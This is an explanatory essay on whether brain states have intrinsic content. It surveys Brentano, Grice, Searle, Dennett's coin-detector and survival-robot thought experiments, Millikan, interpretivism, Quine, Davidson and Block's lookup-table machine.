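# Mental representation and whether brain states have intrinsic content

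## What does it mean for a brain state to be about something?

Mental representation is the capacity of thoughts, perceptions and some brain states to stand for things other than themselves. A memory can be about a holiday, a desire can be about lunch, and a pattern of firing in a rat's brain can stand for a place in a maze. Philosophers call this property intentionality, or aboutness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to a Latin verb for being directed towards a goal or thing, and intentions to act are only one of many kinds of state that have the property. Philosophers disagree over whether these states have aboutness in their own right or only relative to someone who interprets them. They also disagree over which facts about a brain, its surroundings or its history could make a state be about one thing rather than another.

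### A false belief

Anna believes that the corner shop is open, but she walks there and finds the door locked, because the shop closed at six. The content of her belief is that the shop is open, so the belief is true if the shop is open and false if it is not. Here the belief misrepresents, meaning that its content does not match how things are. Perceptions likewise have conditions under which they are accurate, and desires have conditions under which they are satisfied.

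If the belief is also a state of Anna's brain, it has a vehicle, the physical state or structure that carries its content. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference between vehicle and content with a machine that adds. Two physical states of the machine regularly cause a third. One mapping assigns numerals to these states, and another assigns numbers to the numerals, so that the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5. The numerals are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents. A representation has all its effects through its vehicle.

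A theory of mental representation has to explain what makes a physical state a representation at all and what gives it one content rather than another. Martínez (2025) reports in *Mental Representation* that many theorists treat these as separate problems, though some think neither can be solved without the other.

Error is odd because whether a brain state is true or false seems to make no difference to how it leads to the next one. If the shopkeeper had stayed late, the same state of Anna's brain would have been true, and it would have sent her down the street in the same way. Yet people routinely explain behavior by truth and falsity. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a man who misses a train because he thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. If he is wrong about the time by fifteen minutes, that explains why he reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after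 the train has left. The same kind of explanation applies well below the level of belief. Cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, represent the rat's position by their firing, and if they misrepresent it, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food.

### Brentano and the missing object

The modern debate begins with the philosopher Franz Brentano, who wanted a criterion to separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics. In 1874 he proposed that aboutness is the mark of the mental, meaning that every mental phenomenon, and no physical one, has "direction toward an object". For example, when we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, we love something.

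Brentano wrote of the "intentional inexistence" of the object. Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, argues that the phrase means existence *in* the mental act, though readers have often taken it to mean that the object may not exist. Brentano held that science studies only appearances, and in 1874 he was not asking how a mind relates to things outside it. Most analytic philosophers inherited a version of his thesis that concerns propositional attitudes, states such as belief or desire that relate a subject to something that can be true or false. Crane traces that version to Roderick Chisholm and W. V. Quine, writing in the 1950s and 1960s. Brentano had no concept of a propositional attitude, which Bertrand Russell introduced in 1904.

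How people can think about things that don't exist is a real puzzle, and Brentano took it up in 1911. If one house is larger than another, both houses must exist. But a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not exist. Brentano concluded that thinking of something is only "quasi-relational", meaning that the thinker must exist but the object need not. People can also think about real things that are far away, such as a mountain in Tibet, and about things that have not happened yet, such as the explosion of the sun.

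The difficulty also arises when the object is real and nearby. It seems essential to Anna's belief that it concerns that particular shop, but the belief also seems to be a state of Anna, located where she is. The problem is to explain how a state inside her can depend for its identity on a building outside her.

Words, signposts and paintings also seem to be counterexamples to Brentano's thesis, because they are about things but are not mental. The usual reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* sets out, is that they get their aboutness from minds. A sound, for example, is a word only because a speaker or a community gives it a meaning. This reply saves the thesis, but the aboutness of minds must then be explained in some other way.

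### Meaning that can be mistaken

Smoke means fire even if nobody sees it. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called this natural meaning. It may explain part of how aboutness arises in nature, but it cannot explain all of it, because it leaves no room for falsehood. In Grice's example of a rash, one cannot say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles". If he did not have measles, the spots did not mean measles, even if a doctor thought they did.

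Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is half empty. Grice called this nonnatural meaning. We can also say what somebody meant by the rings, whereas nobody means anything by measles spots.

Anna's belief fits neither case well. It can be false, so its content is not natural meaning, but it does not depend on people in the way the rings do. On Grice's analysis, a person means something by an utterance when he or she intends it to produce an effect in an audience, partly through the audience's recognizing that intention. Intending and recognizing are themselves states with content, so the analysis may explain how bells and sentences come to mean things, but it cannot also explain how thoughts come to have content. A theory of mental content must explain how a state can be wrong, as the rings can, without relying on someone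 who intends it to mean something.

### Persons and their parts

When Anna believes that the shop is open, the belief belongs to her as a whole person. When a vision scientist writes that the early visual system judges depth from small differences between the images on the two retinas, the judging belongs to a part of Anna, and she may know nothing about it. Daniel Dennett introduced the terms "personal" and "sub-personal" for this contrast in 1969. Some philosophers object that only a whole living creature can judge or see anything. Dennett replies, in a passage quoted by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that parts of brains do things so much like guessing and deciding that it is reasonable to extend those words to them.

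Even someone who accepts this extension should expect beliefs to differ from states that register depth. Anna's belief rests on reasons, such as her memory of the opening hours, which she can cite to a friend who asks why she went out. The belief may also be conscious, and may have parts that combine like the words of a sentence. A state that registers depth doesn't need to have any of these features, and Shea uses "subpersonal" for exactly those representations whose content does not depend on them.

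A theory of content that works for perceptual states need not work for beliefs, or the reverse. If what a belief is about depends partly on what would count as a good reason for holding it, a theory built from correlations between brain activity and the environment could explain depth perception correctly but leave out part of what determines a belief's content. A theory that starts from the rationality of a whole person explains little about what a layer of visual cortex represents. The evidence also differs, since people have some authority on what their own beliefs are about, but nobody has trustworthy intuitions about what a population of neurons represents.

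Philosophers call the question of how the two levels connect the interface problem, and it remains open. One approach is to break a person's capacity down into simpler capacities of parts, as psychologists did when they divided working memory into components including a store for speech sounds and a sketchpad for visual material. Another is to look for inner symbols whose transitions mirror the person's own reasoning. Some philosophers doubt that any science will connect the levels, because they think explaining people by their reasons is a different sort of task from describing mechanisms.

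### Believing as a relation to an inner state

The search for inner symbols goes with the representational theory of mind. On this theory, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to an inner representation with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives the example of Elvis being dead. Believing, fearing and regretting that Elvis is dead are different relations to the same inner representation, whose content is that Elvis is dead. If Anna had hoped that the shop was open instead of believing it, then on this theory her mind would have used the representation differently, but its content would have been the same.

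Thinking then consists of sequences of such states. Anna goes from *the shop is open* and *if the shop is open, I can get milk* to *I can get milk*. The vehicles cause one another through their physical properties alone, but in an order that makes sense given what they mean. Shea illustrates this with Moniac, a machine that uses water in tanks to compute how money flows through the UK economy. The level in one tank stands for national income, and the level in another stands for imports. Only physical forces move the water, but the engineers arranged the pipes so that the levels track the economy.

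The theory offers an account of how a physical process can respect meaning, but not of where the meaning comes from. On the standard view, as *Problems of representation II* (Ryder 2009) describes it, a belief inherits its content from the representation that features in it, which leaves the question of how the representation gets its content. Some philosophers reject inner representations and hold that a person has beliefs in virtue of the overall pattern of their behavior.

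### Three senses of "intrinsic"

The question of whether brain states have intrinsic content can mean at least three different things, and many arguments go wrong because people use "intrinsic" for all of them.

In one sense, a state's content is intrinsic if it is original, meaning that the state doesn't get it from the content of some other state or agent. Derived content is content that a thing has only because thinkers use or interpret it in a certain way. For example, a reader takes a thermometer's column standing at 3.5 centimeters to mean that the temperature is ten degrees. Ryder points out that if the reader's states also needed a reader to give them content, there would be an infinite regress. So it seems that some states must have original content, and John Searle holds that thoughts do.

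In another sense, intrinsic content is interpreter-independent, meaning that a state would have it even if nobody ever described or interpreted that state. The stars in Orion exist whether or not anyone looks at them, but they form the figure of a hunter only because people see them that way. The question is whether content exists independently of interpreters, like the stars, or depends on them, like the hunter.

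Finally, "intrinsic" can mean internally fixed. Content is internally fixed if exact duplicates from the skin inwards must share it. The best-known challenge to the idea that content is intrinsic in this sense is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, in which two people with matching inner lives think about different liquids because their planets contain different substances.

The content of a brain state can be independent of any interpreter without being fixed by what is inside the brain. Two rats could match cell for cell even though one had learned its way around a maze and the other resembled it by accident. On Shea's account, content depends partly on history, including what a creature has learned from feedback, so the state that represents a place in the first rat might not do so in the second. This history doesn't depend on an interpreter, because the first rat learned the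 maze whether or not anyone was watching.

Suppose a person's concept of a dog got its content from the mental images it brings to mind. The concept's content would not be original, since it would come from other states' content, but it would not require an interpreter. Shea mentions this idea only to note that we would still have to explain how the images get their content. Original content also need not be internally fixed. A thinker may not have borrowed the content of a thought about water from anyone, yet a duplicate of that thinker on Putnam's other planet may be thinking of something else.

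So an argument against intrinsic content in one of these senses may not count against the others. If history helps determine what a rat's brain state represents, then physically identical rats can have brain states with different content, but that gives no reason to think that the content depends on how an observer interprets it.

### What a theory of content has to do

Egan lists four constraints that philosophers widely accept on a theory of content for cognitive neuroscience. Two of them are that the theory should assign determinate contents, specifying what a state represents precisely enough to determine when it is accurate, and that it should allow for misrepresentation. A theory that fails to meet one of these constraints also fails to meet the other. Suppose a theory leaves open whether a state means *dog* or *dog or shaggy brown animal*, and a shaggy brown fox at dusk triggers that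 state. The perceiver has made a mistake only if the state means *dog*, so as long as the meaning is left open, there is no fact about whether the perceiver went wrong.

The theory should also be naturalistic, meaning that it should specify what is enough for a state to have a certain content without using notions such as meaning, reference or truth. Jerry Fodor's slogan, which Egan quotes, is "If aboutness is real, it must be something else". It is easy to violate this constraint by accident. For example, the proposal that a state means *dog* if dogs cause it whenever it is accurate relies on accuracy, which is part of what needs explaining. Shea accepts the constraint and extends it to mental and normative terms, but grants that there may be no account that meets it.

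Egan's remaining constraint is that a theory must fit the contents that scientists actually assign. Many neuroscientists hold that activity in V4, a region of visual cortex, represents the color of things in front of the animal. Martínez notes that a theory would fail this constraint if it implied that V4 activity represents only activity in an earlier visual area. Martínez adds that a theory must allow for contents about things that do not exist, such as tree spirits, and must make representation run in one direction, so that a town does not represent a map just because the map represents the town. William Ramsey, whose conditions Egan also sets out, asks that a theory not count many plainly non-representational things as representations.

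Philosophers agree less on what counts as evidence that a theory assigns the right contents. Ryder appeals to the thoughts we ordinarily attribute to people. A theory that implied every thought means that Bozo is a clown would be about something other than mental content. More seriously, so would a theory that implied people are usually and radically mistaken about what they and others think. This test is sensible for beliefs, but ordinary opinion is worth little for subpersonal states. For those, Shea asks whether the contents a theory assigns explain why behavior succeeds or fails. A theory could pass that test and still imply that some of the contents psychologists now assign are wrong.

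## Do thoughts have content of their own, while words get theirs from thinkers?

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Intentionality* (1983) that intentionality, or aboutness, occurs naturally in thought and that people impose it on language. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he called the intentionality of language derived and grounded it in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain, which he considered biologically more basic.

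Searle explains the distinction with three sentences about thirst. If someone who has drunk nothing all day says "I am thirsty", and this is true, they have a desire to drink, and that desire has intrinsic intentionality. Someone with a dry garden might say "My lawn is thirsty", but nobody thinks the lawn wants anything. The speaker is describing its capacity to absorb water, and Searle calls this "as if" intentionality, which is not really intentionality at all. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". This is not a metaphor, but the sentence has that meaning only because French speakers use the words that way, so its intentionality is derived.

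Searle argues that anyone who gives up the distinction between intrinsic and "as if" intentionality will end up finding minds everywhere, because everything follows laws of nature and so behaves as if it were following a rule or carrying out a project. Daniel Dennett, Searle's main opponent here, also distinguishes people from lawns, but by asking whether we need to attribute beliefs and desires to them to predict what they do. Dennett calls predicting behavior this way the intentional stance.

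Searle's distinction requires content to be intrinsic in two of the three senses. The desire to drink differs from the French sentence because its content is original. It differs from the lawn's "thirst" because its content does not depend on an interpreter. The person wants a drink whether or not anyone says so. The distinction does not require content to be internally fixed, which is the third sense.

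### The regress argument

The usual argument for original content starts from words:

1. Words mean something because thinkers mean something by them.
2. To mean something by a word, a thinker must have states with content, such as an intention to tell somebody about milk.
3. If the content of those states is derived, it comes from further states or agents that have content.
4. This chain cannot go on forever or run in a circle.
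5. So some states have original content.

Some philosophers dispute the opening step. In *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, Speaks (2003) argues that what people believe depends partly on what they are disposed to do with sentences that already have a meaning in their community. On this view, Anna might be able to believe that the shop's license has expired only because she speaks a language in which people talk about licenses. Speaks acknowledges that this account risks being circular, since something must also explain what the community's sentences mean. The view still allows for original content, because it counts the contents of perceptions among the foundations of all other content, but it makes it less likely that beliefs have original content.

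The regress argument is good, but its conclusion is much weaker than Searle's view. It leaves open which states have original content. They could be beliefs, perceptions, or inner symbols from which beliefs inherit their content. Searle holds that only states that are conscious, or could become conscious, are mental. The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris counts as mental even while the believer is asleep, but the myelin around the believer's nerve fibers doesn't, although thinking may depend on it. Someone who accepts subpersonal representations will say that states that could never become conscious have original content too, and the regress argument gives no reason to prefer either answer.

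The argument also leaves open what original content consists in. The five steps would work equally well if a state got its content from being conscious, from what causes it, or from its evolutionary history. They show that some content can't be explained by other content, but not how a physical state could have such content.

### Tools and their users

One way to decide where derived content ends is to ask whose purposes a thing serves. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987), an article for *The Oxford Companion to the Mind*, presents Haugeland's version of this idea. A printed encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for their own use. Suppose engineers put it on a computer that answers typed questions. The computer is still a tool, even if a naive user might take it for a person, and people gave it its only goal, which is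 to answer correctly. A chess computer has the goal of beating its user, and some of its states are about the positions of the pieces. But it is still somebody's tool or toy, so the aboutness of those states seems derived too.

Dennett and Haugeland call this reasoning persuasive but "not really an argument". Some tools get their content from their users, but these examples don't rule out that something people build could have purposes of its own. Appealing to goals is also a problem, because a goal of winning is about winning and so already has content. To say that the chess computer's goal is borrowed and its user's is not, we must already know how to tell original content from derived content.

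### A coin detector in Panama

In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett argues that people's thoughts, like the states of their machines, have no content of their own. The paper begins with an American soft-drink machine that has a device for detecting U.S. quarters. When somebody inserts a quarter, the device goes into a physical state, Q, which "means" that a U.S. quarter is here now. Certain worthless slugs also put it into state Q. The laws of physics explain both responses equally well, and the response to slugs is a mistake only because of the intentions of the people who design, own and use the machine.

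Now somebody moves the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas. Dennett reports in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that standard vending machines could not tell quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from U.S. quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. The machine works exactly as before, but its mistakes are different, because in Panama a U.S. quarter counts as a slug.

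Suppose the machine's counter reads 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States, and the next coin it receives, in Panama, is a quarter-balboa. According to Dennett, whether accepting the coin is an error depends on how the machine got there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it has identified the coin correctly, even if everyone forgot to reset the counter. If it arrived by mistake, its first response means nothing, though it may soon acquire a meaning when people notice that the machine works and start to rely on it.

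Searle could accept all of this, because he thinks the machine has only derived content. The move to Panama shows that the content of state Q is not internally fixed. People could still have original content, because theirs need not be internally fixed either. Dennett needs the further claim that the same rules of interpretation apply to people.

To support it, Dennett imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for an explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have encountered is methane, and they know very little chemistry. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Nothing in their past behavior or current dispositions favors one meaning over the other. Dennett concludes that there is no fact about whether they believed that methane was present or only that some gaseous hydrocarbon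 was.

### The sleeper and the robot

Dennett's second story answers the objection that people, unlike the coin detector, have no makers or owners. Suppose you want to be alive in the year 2401, and the only way is to spend the centuries until then frozen in a capsule. Somebody might decide to build a freeway through a fixed shelter, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move out of danger.

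You will be unconscious, so the robot must make its own plans. It will meet other robots carrying other sleepers and competing for the same energy, so it must work out when to cooperate and whom to trust. Over the centuries it will form goals you never thought of. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission and serve a different one.

If artifacts can have only derived content, then all of this robot's perceptions and plans get their content from you, however different they are from anything you wanted. Dennett calls this position "client centrism" and argues that anyone who holds it must apply it to people as well. Richard Dawkins has described organisms as survival machines that natural selection designed to preserve genes. If the robot's content derives from you, then ours derives from our genes, and we have no original content either. The alternative is to accept that the robot's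 states could mean things in the same way ours do. Dennett recommends this alternative and holds that our intentionality is just as real even though it came from evolution.

Many philosophers dismissed the comparison between people and survival machines as too radical. In his *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett says he was "dumfounded" by their reaction, because the biology behind the comparison is not controversial.

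### Is natural selection a source of derived content?

The biology can be correct without making the content of our thoughts derived. Derived content comes from something that already has content. If Anna writes "milk" on a shopping list, the word is about milk because she already has a thought about milk. But natural selection has no thoughts. Some animals left more offspring than others because of how their brains worked, and their descendants inherited brains of that kind. This may explain why Anna has states with content, just as it may explain why she has a heart, but there was no earlier content for the content of those states to come from.

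Ruth Millikan, who bases her theory of content on natural selection, agrees with this picture of evolution. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, a reply to Dennett, she points out that nobody supposes nature represents its purposes anywhere, and that nothing in natural selection resembles belief or inference.

Unlike the genes, the sleeper wanted to reach 2401 and designed the robot for that purpose, so the robot's states had earlier content to derive from. One can therefore consistently say that the robot starts out with derived content and that people have original content.

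Dennett also compares the written shopping list with a memorized one. He argues that whatever stores the items in the brain has "exactly the same status" as the ink on the paper. The two may well be equally good at guiding Anna around the shop. But she gave the ink its meaning by using a word she understood, whereas she didn't give her neurons meaning that way and doesn't read them.

The robot story works better against the view that nothing people build could ever have original content. If selection can produce original content by shaping brains for certain tasks, it is hard to see why a robot's centuries of solving its own problems could not do the same, even though an engineer built it. Fred Dretske accepted something close to this. In a remark Dennett quotes, he said that we could in principle create an artifact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment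 of creation. Dennett asks how much interaction with the world the artifact would need, and suspects there is no threshold. He may be right, but a gradual change can still be real, as he says of the origin of species.

### What Dennett denies

Dennett says there is no original intentionality. Yet in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* he describes real meaning as "an emergent product of originally meaningless processes". That sounds like original content, since it did not come from earlier content.

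Dennett uses "original intentionality" for something stronger than underived content. His article with Haugeland describes believers in original intentionality as holding that there is always a fact about what a person's state means, whether or not any interpreter could discover it. Someone could reject this claim and still accept that some content is underived. Dennett rejects it because he thinks that what a state means depends on what it is for. If two accounts of what it is for are equally well supported, then in his view no further fact decides between them, since evolution had no intentions that we could consult.

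Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all accept original content in the sense of content that does not come from other content. They disagree about its source:

- Dretske starts from causal relations. A compass needle indicates magnetic north because of what makes it move, and, as the course notes *Robot Intentionality IV* from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi explain, Dretske finds a very modest kind of original intentionality even there.
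- Fodor also looks to causes and laws of nature, and rejects evolutionary accounts as too indeterminate. He made fun of the idea that organisms are artifacts by observing, in a passage Dennett quotes, that we stuff teddy bears and "Mother Nature" stuffs the real ones.
- Millikan looks to what natural selection or learning has selected a state for, an approach called teleosemantics.

None of these sources has content itself or needs an interpreter. So all three philosophers can accept that people are products of evolution without concluding that human thoughts have only derived content.

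Millikan is the hardest of them to place, because Dennett and Haugeland list her as an ally against original intentionality. She and Dennett agree that the coin detector's content depends on what somebody selected it for. But Millikan thinks that what selection has favored is usually definite within fairly close limits, even when we can't find out what it was.

Millikan allows for some real indeterminacy. If a response in an animal's nervous system has been under pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information, each useful for a different purpose, its content may be equivocal. But this indeterminacy would be confined to that one response. She contrasts it with the indeterminacy that Dennett takes from W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, which arises because we have to interpret a person's beliefs and desires all together.

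The indeterminacy in the glug case is also limited. Perhaps no fact settles whether the tribe's word means methane or gaseous hydrocarbons in general, but it clearly doesn't mean rain. If so, the belief the tribe expresses with it could have original content that is less precise than a chemist's. Cases like this count against the idea that content is always exact. To show that no content is original, Dennett also needs the claim that what a state is for depends on interpretation.

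Millikan thinks this is backwards. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You have no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city unless you think somebody drew it as a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give you reason to expect more only if you assume that something designed the creature to act sensibly. So for Millikan, interpreting a creature as having beliefs and desires works only because selection has already shaped the creature, and what selection favored does not depend on an interpreter.

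## Does a state have content only when someone interprets it?

Millikan holds that selection gives a creature its beliefs before anybody interprets it. Interpretivists hold instead that having beliefs and desires consists in being well interpreted as having them. So Anna's belief about the shop consists only in the fact that the best interpretation of her includes it. The view's best-known defenders still hold that attributions of belief can be objectively right or wrong.

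### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. You could calculate it from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics, which Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls taking the physical stance. This should always work in principle, but the calculation would be far too long to carry out. You could instead take the design stance, which means studying the program and assuming that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. People take the design stance when they look at an alarm clock and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails if the clock breaks or is filled with liquid helium.

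Predicting a good chess program's moves takes too long even from the design stance. Most players instead take the intentional stance, assuming that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. They can seldom predict the exact move this way, but they can usually narrow the possibilities to about half a dozen.

To use the intentional stance on a creature, you first work out what it ought to believe, mostly truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. You then work out what it ought to want, starting with basics such as food, comfort and survival, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because they correctly believe that Jones told them so and that Jones is usually reliable.

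Dennett then makes a claim he calls perverse. All it takes to be a believer is that this strategy reliably predicts your behavior, and your beliefs are the ones the most predictive interpretation attributes to you.

Counting anything as a believer if we can predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it seems far too generous. A lectern would qualify, because it behaves exactly as it would if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so the interpretation gives us no new predictive power. He does include the thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test: whether attributing beliefs and desires unifies behavior that no single physical explanation covers. An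 animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many stimuli, and chemistry is unlikely to reveal what they have in common. A thermostat would seem to fail the test, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

It is also unclear what a thermostat's beliefs would be about. The same device could regulate the water level in a tank, so nothing inside it makes its states about heat. But suppose you give it eyes that can recognize shivering people, teach it that Winnipeg is cold in December, and let it buy its own fuel. With each addition, the same mechanism would work in fewer environments. Dennett argues that eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Even then, the content of its beliefs is not fixed internally, because they are about this boiler and not an identical one elsewhere only because it is connected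 to this one.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians with enough computing power could predict everything we do from physics alone. To them, we would be like thermostats, so it might seem that we are believers only from the point of view of less intelligent observers. Dennett replies that Martians who only predicted each movement would miss a real regularity. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, and nearly all of them will affect the market in the same way. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

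### How a pattern can be real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say exactly what kind of fact this is. His main example is a set of frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black squares. It also adds a different amount of random noise to each frame.

The obvious way to send somebody a frame is to give the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits. It may be shorter to describe the squares and then list the exceptions. Suppose that each dot has a 10% chance of being the wrong color, so that a frame has about 90 exceptions. Each of these would need a ten-bit address, so a simple list would save nothing. But a better code can exploit the fact that exceptions are rare. If *p* is the chance that a dot is an exception, the lowest average cost per dot in bits is

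h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.1 this is 0.469, so the exceptions in a frame of 900 dots take about 422 bits, plus a few more to describe the squares. At 25% noise the exceptions take about 730 bits. At 50% noise they take the full 900, so describing the squares saves no bits, and the frame both looks random and effectively is random.

On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody could come up with that description. If you convert a noisy frame into a string of hexadecimal digits, people will no longer see any squares, but the pattern is still there.

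The Game of Life shows how this might apply to minds. It is a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on. Certain groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and in principle you could use them to build a computer that plays chess against itself. If you used the rule for cells to predict what this computer will do, you would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over a vast number of steps. Somebody who realized it was playing chess could instead look for White's best move. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage it. Dennett says we save as much effort when we predict that somebody will duck if we throw a brick at them.

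This is a good reply to the view that beliefs are only a useful fiction. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in human affairs, but Dennett points out that nobody has got rich by betting on them. However, the criterion is easy to meet, since any regularity that saves a single bit will pass. It also doesn't explain aboutness, because the black squares are a real pattern but are not about anything. If beliefs are real patterns, we can describe them only by saying what somebody thinks and wants, and we still need to know what makes such a description correct.

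### Where interpreters can differ

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the color of the next dot. Jones expects plain squares and is wrong a third of the time. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, but has to calculate much more for each bet. Both can make money, so both patterns are real. How often each method succeeds and how much work it takes are objective facts, but which one to use depends on how much time the interpreter has and how serious mistakes are.

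Dennett thinks the same can happen with people. Jones and Brown may interpret a woman, Ella, in ways that mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions. If they are right about equally often, and their mistakes show no pattern that either could use to improve, there may be no fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Dennett applies this even to whether Ella intends to kill herself. If she does kill herself, Jones, who predicted she would not, can treat the failure as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting her order at a restaurant.

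This is hard to accept, because there is surely evidence about what somebody intends in the last moments before they act. Dennett agrees, but says that an interpreter who looked for such evidence earlier would have to give up the intentional stance and study the details of how Ella works. That explains why neither interpreter could have seen the evidence, but not why it should have no bearing on what Ella intended. In the 1981 paper, Dennett had also said that the threat of radically different but equally good interpretations is "practically negligible" for human beings. So his argument shows at most that such ties are possible.

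### Learning a language from scratch

The idea that the evidence might not settle what people mean comes from W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). In his example, a linguist visits people whose language no outsider has studied. They say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit", but also as "undetached part of a rabbit", since whenever one is present, so is the other. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before won't help, because the linguist can adjust the translation of "same" to fit either answer. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

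Donald Davidson extended this from translation to belief. His radical interpreter starts by finding out which sentences speakers hold true, and when. For example, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. He does so because of what the sentence means and what he believes about the weather. An interpreter who knew either of these could easily work out the other, but at first the interpreter knows neither.

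Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. The sentence then probably means that it is raining. Kurt can still make mistakes, for instance if a sprinkler wets his window. But if an interpretation implied that he was wrong about almost everything, that would be a reason to reject it. Davidson thought that charity is a condition of having beliefs at all, not merely a useful assumption about sensible people.

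Even perfect charity does not determine what individual words refer to. A language might have the names "Paris", "Rome" and "Lima", and the predicate "is in Europe", which applies to Paris and Rome. An interpreter could shift the references so that "Paris" refers to Rome, "Rome" to Lima and "Lima" to Paris. If the predicate shifts the same way, "is in Europe" applies to Rome and Lima.

| Sentence | True on the ordinary scheme if | True on the shifted scheme if | Result on both |
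|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in Europe" | Paris is either Paris or Rome | Rome is either Rome or Lima | True |
| "Rome is in Europe" | Rome is either Paris or Rome | Lima is either Rome or Lima | True |
| "Lima is in Europe" | Lima is either Paris or Rome | Paris is either Rome or Lima | False |

The same method works for relations. "Is north of" applies to the pair Paris and Lima, so on the shifted scheme it applies to the pair Rome and Paris, and "Paris is north of Lima" remains true. Sentences with "not", "and", "some" and "every" also keep their truth values. Hilary Putnam showed that one can choose the shift so that every sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. Since both schemes make the same sentences true, charity gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

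Davidson thought this sort of indeterminacy was as harmless as being able to give the same air temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius. Dennett objects that this analogy makes indeterminacy look trivial, whereas Ella's two interpreters make different predictions. The analogy fits the permutation argument better, because people who used the two schemes for the three cities would never disagree about which sentences were true. But even here it seems to leave something out, since most of us think that when we talk about Paris, we are talking about Paris and not Rome.

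One might reply that "Paris" refers to Paris because that city causes people to use the name. Putnam answered that "causes" is just another word, so we can shift its reference too. David Lewis objected that if reference has to satisfy some condition, reinterpreting the sentence that states the condition does not make a scheme satisfy it. He proposed that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural properties, meaning those that mark real similarities between things rather than grouping them arbitrarily. On the shifted scheme, "is in Europe" applies to whatever comes one place after a European city on an arbitrary circle, which is a less natural property than being in Europe.

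Lewis's reply doesn't count against the shifted names by themselves, because Rome is as natural an object as Paris. It works only because of the predicates that have to go with those names. Many ordinary words, such as "shop", also pick out groups that matter to people but not to physics. The reply therefore needs an objective ranking of properties by degree of naturalness, and some philosophers doubt that there is one. If there is, something that no interpreter supplies helps to fix content. Lewis could accept this. Byrne points out in *Interpretivism* that Lewis was asking how the facts about a person determine what that person believes, not how anyone could find out.

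### Machines and puppets that behave like believers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that seems to show that having beliefs depends on what produces the behavior, not just on being predictable. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After your reply, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass as his Aunt Bertha for an hour if the programmers chose all the replies she would give.

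Such a machine could never be built. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of a hundred such sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But Block is criticizing a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

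*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine fails because of its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. An interpretivist could also say that the machine is hardly connected to the world. It prints sentences about milk but has never seen milk and cannot buy any, so its states might be no more about milk than a simple thermostat's are about heat. This second reply works only against the version of the machine that types. Block argues that a robot could use the same method for all its behavior. If its eyes worked like a camera that records black and white dots, it could receive only finitely many sequences of images in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each.

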